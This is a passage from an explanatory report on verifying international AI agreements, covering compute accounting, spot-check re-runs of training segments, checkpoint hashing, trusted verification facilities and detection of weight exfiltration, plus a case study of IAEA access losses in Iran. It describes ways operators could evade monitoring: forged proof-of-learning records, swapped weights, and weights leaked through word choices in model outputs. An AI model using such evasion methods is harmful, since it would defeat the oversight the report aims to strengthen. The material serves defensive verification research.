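| Ten periods together, fully systematic errors | 25% |

The third row is probably the most realistic, and its result is much closer to the bad one than the good one. Many errors in a computing account would persist from month to month, because inspectors would be using the same assumptions about the same chips. They would also recur across sites, so adding together twenty data centres would not help much if they all had the same model of chip and inspectors had misjudged its efficiency.

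If each of the ten periods were tested separately and the errors were independent, at least one test would detect the diversion about 94% of the time. But an honest operator would also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, which is much higher than with the cumulative test.

Even the 92% chance of detection comes too late to stop the run, because inspectors would test after the tenth period. If they planned to test after five periods instead, they would have about a 70% chance of detecting the diversion, with half the run still to go. The 70% figure again assumes independent errors.

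If the errors are fully systematic, inspectors can solve the problem only with a better estimate. To detect the whole diversion 95% of the time, they would have to reduce the error from 10% to about 3%. They could calibrate their estimate by watching the site closely for a few weeks, but an operator who planned to cheat could run the chips inefficiently during those weeks and speed them up afterwards.

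How well accounting works depends at least as much on the threshold as on the error. If an AI inspectorate could somehow match the 1% error expected at plutonium plants, its uncertainty over a year at the invented site would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about an eighth of a 10^26 FLOP threshold, which is much better than at Rokkasho, where the uncertainty is ten significant quantities. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same uncertainty would be nearly thirteen times the threshold, and accounting would be about as weak as it is for plutonium.

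### Making the account smaller

Inspectors can also reduce the amount of computing they have to estimate. The IAEA's rules for drawing material balance areas encourage inspectors to use seals and cameras where these can show that no flow has gone unmeasured. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest that an operator could divide some of its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow connections to anything outside. The groups could still run finished models for customers, but the slow connections would keep them from taking part in a large training run.

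Inspectors could then leave those chips out of the account, however efficiently they ran. If the invented data centre put 60,000 of its chips into restricted groups, inspectors would need to account for only 40,000. A 10% error would fall to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP over 30 days, and the chance of detecting a diversion of 10^25 FLOP in one period would rise from 25% to 78%. The chance over ten periods would be at least as high, even if the errors were fully systematic.

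Inspectors could check the network equipment and cables, seal them, and use cameras to make sure nobody added a faster connection. This looks more promising than trying to estimate everything precisely. In this case, unlike most, continuity of knowledge about hardware would support a claim about computing.

The method has drawbacks. Slow connections might rule out legitimate services that handle images or video, and an operator might object to losing the ability to move chips between training and inference. Researchers are also finding ways to train models across poorly connected sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that such advances might make the limits ineffective, so inspectors would have to review the limits regularly.

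### Nothing to weigh except a checkpoint

Computing operations leave no stock to measure once they finish, so the opening and closing inventories are always zero. The equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) therefore reduces to the computing performed minus the computing explained.

The result of training lasts, so a developer can save a checkpoint, stop, and resume from it weeks later. This makes slow diversion possible. The ten diversions of 10^25 FLOP add up to one large training run only because each continues from the checkpoint the previous one left; otherwise the operator would have ten much smaller models.

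An inspectorate shouldn't reset its account to zero every year. If it did, an operator could divert 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the autumn and 4 × 10^25 the following spring without exceeding the threshold in either year. The inspectorate would have to carry unaccounted-for computing forward for as long as a checkpoint made with it could still be useful.

The account would also need an entry for checkpoints that arrive from elsewhere. If a developer brought in a model that had already received 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training, the hypothetical data centre could take it to the threshold with another 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Inspectors who counted only the computing done on the site would see a small training run.

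Checkpoints are harder to account for than plutonium because they can be copied. A plant that ships 10 kg of plutonium has 10 kg less in stock, but a data centre can send a checkpoint to another site and keep the original, and both sites can then continue training from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that releasing trained weights creates a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

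Inspectors also cannot tell from the size of a checkpoint how much computing went into it. The size depends on how many weights the model has and how precisely the developer stores them, so it is the same after a day of training as after a month. To record the amount of computing used, inspectors would need a trustworthy history of the training run that produced the checkpoint.

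## Can inspectors follow a training run and the weights it produces?

If a developer keeps a detailed record of a training run, inspectors can repeat randomly chosen parts of it and check that the recorded steps lead to the final weights. Researchers have done this on models with up to two billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Following the finished weights is much harder, because people can copy the file.

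### Recognising a file by its hash

A cryptographic hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single weight in a two-terabyte model changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give inspectors the hash of a checkpoint now and show them the checkpoint only if they ask for it later. The inspectors then recalculate the hash, and a match shows that the file is the one the developer committed to.

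Developers can also combine many hashes into one with a Merkle tree. A computer hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash is left. For 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds. To prove later that a particular checkpoint was among them, the developer has to supply only that checkpoint and ten hashes.

A hash, like the scratches inside a metal seal, lets inspectors recognise something they have recorded before. But if a developer hashes a false record, the hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs training jobs for engineers and keeps a signed record with hashes of the data and the model. This works well if the platform is independent. Under a treaty, the party being inspected would usually own the platform, so inspectors would need a way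 to test whether the record was true.

### Shavit's proposal

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed such a test for agreements on AI, and much of the later work builds on it. (Chinchilla is the name of a language model.) The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly stops the chip and copies the weights in its memory. The copy goes to the owner's storage. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust.
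2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with its settings, its data in order, and checkpoints saved along the way. At first the inspectors receive only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each one, the developer has to produce the training record that explains it.
4. Inspectors re-run parts of that record to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. If the record is genuine, they check whether the run broke any rules.

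The copies in the first step have to be made at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one. The third step matters most because it ties the record to the machines. Without it, a developer could present a perfect record of a harmless run while the chips were doing something else. A large model has so many weights that inventing a second training history that ended in exactly the same ones would probably be very hard.

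Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. If an owner has 100,000 chips and the run uses 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the threshold in the invented agreement, inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the number rises to about 24,000 a year. These figures assume that each chip saves a copy about once every ten days.

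Sixty chips a year is very few to inspect, but the guarantee is limited. It covers only runs that continue to at least twice the threshold, and inspectors may learn of a violation a month after the model is finished. Shavit proposes setting the scheme's threshold at a fraction of the real one and sampling chips continually, which would take more inspections. The scheme also needs chips with secure built-in software, which many existing chips lack.

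### Re-running a sample of the segments

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit therefore adapted a method called proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues had published in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model. The developer divides the run into segments, with a checkpoint at each end. A checker loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the training steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

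Suppose a run has n segments, of which m are false, and inspectors choose k at random after the developer has committed to the record. Their chance of choosing at least one false segment is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

The table gives exact values for a run with 1,000 segments.

| Segments re-run | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
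| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

For a given share of false segments, the number of segments inspectors need to re-run hardly depends on the length of the training run, which makes the method attractive for very large runs.

In the invented data centre, an operator might declare a month-long run, skip a tenth of it, and use the chips for hidden training instead. This would free about 10^25 FLOP a month. Inspectors who re-ran three randomly chosen segments a month would have about a 79% chance of catching a false one within five months, and a 96% chance within ten. The odds rise because each draw is a new chance to catch the operator, whereas an error in estimating the site's total computing may repeat every month. Inspectors would still need to account for that total, because the operator could leave the hidden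 work out of the record and rely on the uncertainty in the estimate.

An operator might also need only one false segment. It could train a better model at a secret site and swap those weights into the declared run halfway through, leaving every other segment genuine. Inspectors who re-run 30 of 1,000 segments would have a 3% chance of choosing the false one. They might improve their chances by measuring how far the weights moved in every segment and re-running those with the largest jumps, though this defence is an inference from how the method works. The operator could avoid it by spreading the change over many segments, but that would create more false segments for inspectors to find.

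### Tests on real training runs

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested spot checks on very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In some runs, a simulated cheat skipped part of the training and filled the gap with copies of the last real checkpoint. The checker re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each. It caught every run in which half the training had been skipped and missed 2–4% of those with 30% skipped. With 10% skipped, it missed 31–49%, although the formula predicts at most 35%. Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments were selected.

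The check accepted every honest run for two types of model and wrongly rejected 4.4% for the third, an image classifier. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because the checker first trained a reference model. The spot check itself took less than 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to recognise fabricated runs from statistics, without re-running any training, and did little better than chance.

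They identify two weaknesses that would matter a great deal in a treaty. The first is that if inspectors announce during the run which segments they have chosen to check, and the developer knows how many they will choose, the developer can cheat safely after the last choice. Inspectors could avoid this by deciding on each segment separately, with the same small probability of checking it. The second is that the method as described doesn't require the segments to join up, so a developer could submit genuine segments from one run and the finished model from another. Inspectors would have to check that every segment starts from the weights with which the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. They can make this check, the closest equivalent in training to an unbroken seal, by comparing hashes, without re-running anything.

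*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds this kind of chain into the training software. After each update, the software fingerprints the weights, hashes the data and adds both to a signed record in which each entry depends on the one before. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates during the run. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion weights. For the largest model, split between two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected nearly all cases where someone added, removed or swapped enough training data to plant hidden behaviour in the model. It also caught attempts to alter the weights without changing the fingerprint, unless the alteration made no meaningful difference to the model's output.

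These are the strongest results so far, but they depend on a signing program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it, which is reasonable for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research results. The assumption is less safe for a government with its own code-breakers, so inspectors would want the signing done on hardware they controlled.

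Inspectors can also look for traces of the data in the model, which takes less compute. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that a checkpoint tends to fit the data it has just seen unusually well. If a developer claims to have used certain documents in a segment, inspectors can check whether the checkpoint from the end of that segment fits those documents unusually well. This can expose a developer who skipped some of the declared data. It is much worse at detecting extra data, as Liu and Sharma point out, because a model that has memorised all the declared data may also have learned from other data. Under an agreement that bans certain kinds of training, inspectors most need to find the extra data.

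### Attacks on the record

Later researchers found ways to forge proof-of-learning records that pass the check, using less computation than honest training. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such forgeries, and the cheating they simulated was not specially designed to pass a re-run.

Proof of learning was meant to stop someone who had stolen a model from claiming to have trained it. Under a treaty, it would have to withstand stronger attacks. Shavit points out that a developer hiding a violation knows the true history of the run and might pay twice the cost of training to produce a convincing false history. The developer might, for example, construct artificial data that push the weights in the desired direction and pass the data off as ordinary text. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to develop tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-runs.

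Some simple rules would make forgery harder. An agreement could require the developer to start every run from random weights generated by an agreed formula, so that nobody could disguise one long run as several short ones. The developer could also hand over hashes of the data and settings before training starts, when it doesn't yet know which weights the chips will save. Shavit notes that this is difficult for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. The developer would have to commit to a record before knowing how inspectors will examine it, and inspectors may have better tests in a few years.

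### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Two runs of the same calculation can give slightly different weights even when nobody cheats. Chips round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, for instance, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order, and the differences grow as training goes on.

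Inspectors could allow for this by accepting any result that is close enough. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance by re-running honest segments and measuring the error as a share of the distance the weights had moved. For the image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. A wide tolerance can let cheating through. In one test, the cheat stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment, and the segment still passed because its error of 58% was below the 65% limit.

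The alternative is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed training by 1.6–8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight H100 chips. Some ways of dividing a model among chips are much harder to make repeatable. With current software, doing so cuts the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64–89%, and the paper proposes writing new software for that case.

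Repeating the calculation exactly doesn't necessarily require the same type of chip. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that another machine can imitate the original rounding if the operator records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they handled together. Cankaya has demonstrated this for running a finished model with four billion weights, although the imitation is still slow. For training, the record must also include the optimiser state, which usually consists of running averages of earlier adjustments. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer commit to this state at the ends of each segment, because training that resumes without it takes a different path.

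Exact repetition of a training run is worth a slowdown of a few per cent. It removes the need to tolerate small differences between runs, which a cheat could exploit, and makes any mismatch much easier to interpret. It could also save a great deal of storage.

### Where could inspectors re-run secret work?

A developer won't give its weights and data to a rival state's inspectors, and the inspectors won't trust a re-run on the developer's own computers. Shavit suggested doing the re-run on a small group of chips that both sides trust, cut off from all networks. The developer would bring the data there, both sides would confirm that the data matched the earlier hashes, and only the verdict would leave.

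How large the facility must be depends on the length of the segments. Suppose the invented data centre spends a month on one run, and inspectors want to re-run 30 segments within a month:

| Segments in the run | Length of each | Chips needed for the re-run | Storage for checkpoints of 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 minutes | 3,000 | 2,000 TB |
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 300 | 20,000 TB |

Shorter segments need fewer chips but many more checkpoints, and saving the optimiser state too would multiply the storage several times. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by choosing segments after each pass through the data and letting the developer delete the rest. If the calculation can be repeated exactly, the developer can instead keep occasional checkpoints and regenerate the ones in between.

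Choosing whose chips to use is harder. Cankaya reports that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. One example is CIVET, which measured radiation from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes or no. A machine that can re-run AI training is far too complicated for either side to prove that it has no hidden flaw.

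Cankaya's solution is to avoid shared chips altogether. The facility would have at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three receive the same data and do the same calculation, and nothing leaves unless their answers agree. The main requirements are:

- The computers sit inside the developer's own data centre, so secret data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.
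- Inspectors send in their questions through a link that physically carries data in only one direction.
- Both sides receive a copy of everything that comes out, through glass splitters simple enough to examine under a microscope.
- The answer is as short as possible, and the developer's equipment sends it on at a changed time, so that the inspectors' machine can't hide a message in the timing.
- The computers that repeat the calculation never see the claimed result, so they can't simply copy it.
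- Guards and cameras protect the room, and inspectors check samples of the equipment.

If the inspectors' computer were deliberately made to give a wrong answer, the resulting disagreement would leak one bit of secret information, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya thinks the facility might fit in three server racks, but leaves open how to install the machines and how to supply them with power securely.

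Nobody has built such a facility for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart call the need for mutually trusted computing a "tall order", but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances, some with existing hardware. That may be true of simple rules, such as a limit on the number of chips, but Scher and Thiergart's caution is better founded when it comes to replaying a frontier training run.

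### Proof without a shared facility

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about the data. It would let a developer convince inspectors of this without showing anyone the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove a particular model produced an answer, and others that prove each training step followed from the recorded data and weights.

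Proving a whole training run is difficult because it takes so much computation. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of about 2,000 words or word fragments through a model with 13 billion weights, and training involves millions of such passes in both directions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove only random samples of the run, and would also have devices on the network hash the data passing between machines. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of making the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each word, both of which are increasingly important in frontier AI.

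Proving only the result of training takes less computing. With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that a hidden set of weights reaches a stated score on chosen texts. This could help verify a limit on what a model can do, but it wouldn't establish how much computing went into the model, since a developer could reach the same score in different ways.

### Can anyone prove there is no second copy?

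A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that no other copies exist. Searching other computers for the hash wouldn't rule out copies either, because anyone could change one weight by a tiny amount and get a model that works just as well but has a different hash. Shavit accepts that people could copy the weights from a forbidden run undetectably and use them on consumer hardware, and leaves this problem out of the proposal.

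Inspectors could put the weights in sealed storage. They would hash the file, then lock the drive in a sealed container and check the seal at each visit, as they do with plutonium. This preserves a reference copy in case of a later dispute about what the developer trained. But the seal covers only that drive, and a developer with a valuable model will want to use the model.

Inspectors could also try to show that other machines are empty. Cankaya describes filling all of a computer's memory and disks with random data, then demanding pieces of it at short notice. If the computer returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room for anything else. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks, and it doesn't cover a drive that somebody removed the day before. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory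 every few minutes to erase new checkpoints before anyone can send them elsewhere. That would require a much faster method than the one Cankaya describes.

### Limiting what leaves the building

A more practical approach is to keep the weights inside a monitored building and control everything that goes out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It sits on every data connection between the data centre and the outside world, hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. It also resets the timing and other details of each message, because an operator could hide information in them.

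Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and ask the operator to account for the original data in a secure facility. With 3,200 such requests, they would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand. The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the run itself.

But a data centre that serves customers has to send out answers, and an operator can hide pieces of the weights in them, for example by choosing between equally good words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced each answer, allowing for normal numerical differences, and tests this on models with three billion to 30 billion weights. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026)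 adds a test that inspectors can apply after every answer, indefinitely, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed level. In trials on four models, the test failed to detect some attacks within 250 answers when they leaked only a few hundredths of a binary digit per token (a word or part of a word).

Even that low rate adds up at a large site, which produces a lot of text. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the invented data centre produces 100 tokens a second, and each token leaks 0.03 binary digits. The two-terabyte model would leak in full in about 20 months, or in five if the operator first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. These times are pessimistic, because by then the test would have far more than 250 answers to work with and might well catch the leak. But they show that inspectors have to set the limit for the whole site rather than for each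 answer.

Other routes need physical protection. An employee could carry the whole model out on a pocket-sized drive. Data can also leak through power cables and radio signals, and Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below about 1,000 bits a second than to eliminate them. At that rate, leaking the two-terabyte file would take about 500 years.

### Checking which model is running

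Inspectors could check what the declared chips are running instead of looking for copies. Some chips can create a protected area that signs a statement about the model inside it. Scher and Thiergart would use this to confirm that the model inspectors test is the same one the developer trains or offers to customers. This would prevent developers from evading a capability limit by submitting a weaker model for testing.

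The technology exists, but AI companies make little use of it for this purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Nvidia documents the feature for its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI services examined lets customers use the feature to verify an answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between the protection now on sale and the protection needed to resist a hostile state with physical access to the chips.

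Inspectors who only want to rule out training may not need to identify the model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that ordinary use of a finished model has and frontier training can't have. The check would not reveal the work being done.

These checks cover only chips that inspectors already monitor. If somebody has taken a copy of the weights to an undeclared site, an accurate report from the declared site won't help inspectors find it.

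### Models with more than one parent

The discussion so far covers models with a single history, from random starting weights to a final file. Developers often build one model from another, which makes the history harder to follow.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually for a particular task. It changes the hash, so inspectors comparing only hashes would see what looks like an unrelated file. If the developer records the hash of the starting model, the chain of records continues. If not, inspectors may still be able to link the two models by comparing their weights, since a lightly fine-tuned model resembles its parent. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two language models are independent, which can suggest a connection but don't show when or where the extra training happened.

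Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and developers can use it to get around a computing threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two copies, and trains each with another 3.5 × 10^25 on different data. Each copy has used 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the developer then averages their weights, the merged model draws on 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training, although the averaging itself takes almost no computing. The merged model may not be as good as one trained in a single run of that size, but an agreement would still need a rule for counting it, and inspectors would need the records of both copies.

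Distillation is worse for inspectors. A developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities. The new model can start from random weights and have a complete, accurate training record that passes every re-run. It might need only 10^24 FLOP, even if the older model took 10^26. Inspectors could confirm that the recorded data produced the new weights, but a hash of a text doesn't reveal who or what wrote it. Distillation also requires only the older model's answers, so even perfect control over its weights wouldn't stop a customer from copying some of its abilities.

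An agreement could require developers to declare every parent model and every model whose output they used as training data. Inspectors could check the declared parents by hash and replay. To find undeclared ones, they would have to rely on statistical tests, interviews and whistleblowers.

### This run, but not the only copy

Inspectors could in principle check a claim that a particular run produced particular weights. They would need an agreed random start, segments that join up, enough successful re-runs, and a link between the record and the chips used. The final hash would then identify the model. With the methods available in late 2026, inspectors could do this convincingly for a small model and a cooperative developer. For a frontier model and a hostile state, they would still need defences against forged records and somewhere to do the re-runs.

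Inspectors have no equivalent test for the claim that these are the only weights, because the evidence against it could be on any disk in the world. At most, they could establish an upper limit on how much data has left a building since they began to control it. If all the hidden leaks together stayed below 1,000 bits per second, less than four gigabytes would escape in a year. That is about 0.2% of the two-terabyte model, but nearly enough for a complete distilled model with two billion weights. The limit holds only if the controls were in place before training began, so inspectors could not establish it for the many powerful models that will already exist when an agreement takes effect.

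## What happened when nuclear inspectors lost access?

Nuclear inspectors in Iran first lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making, and later of how much enriched uranium it had. (Centrifuges enrich uranium gas by spinning it very fast.) The IAEA says it urgently needs to recover its knowledge of the uranium but will never be able to restore its knowledge of the centrifuges. Inspectors can weigh the uranium again if they find it, but no measurement made now would show how many centrifuges a workshop made in 2023.

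### Recordings kept under seal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. It also accepted more monitoring than ordinary safeguards require, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and a year later Iran began abandoning its commitments in stages. In February 2021, after its parliament passed a new law, Iran ended the extra monitoring.

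The IAEA and Iran then agreed on a stopgap, initially for three months. The cameras and other instruments would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under IAEA seal, and inspectors would not see them unless Iran returned to the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes an extension to 24 June 2021, and the arrangement lasted until June 2022.

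Leaving recording equipment in place is a good way to bridge an access gap, a period when inspectors can't observe what they are supposed to. Inspectors won't know what is happening during the gap, but they may be able to find out later. This works only if the equipment keeps recording, the recordings survive and the state eventually hands them over.

Iran used the recordings as leverage. According to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if sanctions ended and erase them if sanctions remained after three months. In April 2022 an Iranian envoy repeated that inspectors would not see the recordings until all parties restored the deal, as Press TV's *Iran envoy* (2022) reported. Iran doesn't seem to have erased them, since they were still under seal that September.

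The record was already incomplete by then. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj had damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data, and inspectors could not install replacement cameras until December. They were not certain whether the workshop had made anything in between. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) concluded that the agency could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of rotor tubes and bellows, two important centrifuge parts.

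The agency thought it could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the recordings that survived. This test is weaker because a declaration could match every recording and still leave out whatever the Karaj workshop made while no camera was running.

At this stage inspectors had lost track of the production of equipment, but ordinary safeguards continued, so they still knew a good deal about Iran's stock of uranium. They visited the enrichment plants and counted the installed centrifuges. They had to estimate how much uranium was inside the running machines, but could measure it once the operator took it out. In August 2022, they estimated that Iran had 55.6 kg of uranium gas enriched up to 60%, and verified 36.5 kg in one storage area.

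### Iran has the cameras removed

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove all the equipment installed for the 2015 deal, saying that it went beyond Iran's obligations under its safeguards agreement. Inspectors took down 27 cameras, a flow meter at a heavy-water plant and an enrichment monitor at Natanz. The enrichment monitor had tracked the uranium gas in the pipes and let inspectors follow the work remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The IAEA stored the equipment under seal at the sites where it had been used.

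The agency then gave a rare estimate of how long a gap it could tolerate. If the recordings stayed under seal and the equipment was back within three to four weeks, inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations. A longer gap would require much stricter measures.

The limit is probably short because inspectors can work out the most a workshop could have made in a few weeks. Suppose Iran's workshops could make at most 100 centrifuges a month. In a four-week gap they could make fewer than 100, which wouldn't change Iran's total much. In three years they could make 3,600, enough for more than 20 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) of the size Iran was using at Fordow in 2022. Iran could also open new workshops in that time, and then it could make more than 100 a month.

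The equipment was not reinstalled. In September 2022, 12 weeks after the removal, the IAEA described what it would need to fill the gap in another report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Iran would have to provide all its production records, and inspectors would have to apply additional measures and check that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

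By May 2025 the IAEA (2025) had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and said this would "not be possible to restore". Inspectors could still visit the three enrichment plants, where more than 20,000 centrifuges were installed in June 2025, but they could not tell how many others Iran had made and put elsewhere.

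### The uranium after the strikes of June 2025

Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Inspectors had been at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June and at the pilot plant in Natanz on 11 June, so their information was only days old when the attacks began. The IAEA estimated in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it.

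This was a very good estimate, since the 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the 8 kg that inspectors hadn't verified contained only about a fifth of one. But readers can easily mistake the figure for a current one. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) still gave it as the stockpile that Iran "maintains".

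Iran may have moved the uranium almost immediately. On 13 June its foreign minister wrote to the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. By the end of June he had withdrawn all inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium.

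Inspectors had lost track of the uranium's quantity, location and form at the same time. Some of it might still be in its containers, some might be under rubble, and Iran might have converted or further enriched some of it.

Iran stored some of its most highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, notes that when Iran built the tunnels two decades earlier, it declared that it might use them to store nuclear material in case of military strikes. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack.

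The strikes may also have destroyed some of the remaining evidence about centrifuges. In 2022 the IAEA had put cameras and unwatched recordings from centrifuge workshops into storage on site, and the strikes hit workshops or other buildings at the Tehran Research Centre, Karaj and Isfahan. An encrypted copy in another country would have been safe from the strikes, and Iran could still have kept the key.

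Inspectors regained access to the undamaged sites for a while. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported in February that they had visited every one at least once since the war, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the day after that report, and inspections stopped. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026.

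In February the IAEA reported that it could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities". In June it reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not verify the size of the stockpile at all.

### The plant at Isfahan that nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, the day before the war, Iran told the IAEA it intended to establish a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels.

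In this case inspectors never had any continuity of knowledge to lose. They have a name and a declaration, but no first visit to compare later ones with. If they get in next year and find an empty hall, they may find traces of uranium on the surfaces, but they won't have a list of the equipment that was there in 2025.

A rule called modified Code 3.1 requires a state to send design information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, a state could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021, although the IAEA says Iran had no right to do so on its own.

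### Why Iran refuses access

Iran says normal inspections are impossible while it is under threat of attack. In February 2026 it called them "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and said that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. In September it called the demand for routine inspections "irrational", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). In November it cited the US president's public threats against its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that information held by the IAEA would stay confidential, the Associated Press reports. At the same time, it said it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed.

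The IAEA maintains that the safeguards agreement is still in force and that Iran can't suspend it or make it conditional on the removal of threats. The agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution about Iran's nuclear programme. In September 2026 the board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026). At a council meeting the following month, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He said Iran was legally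 obliged to do so.

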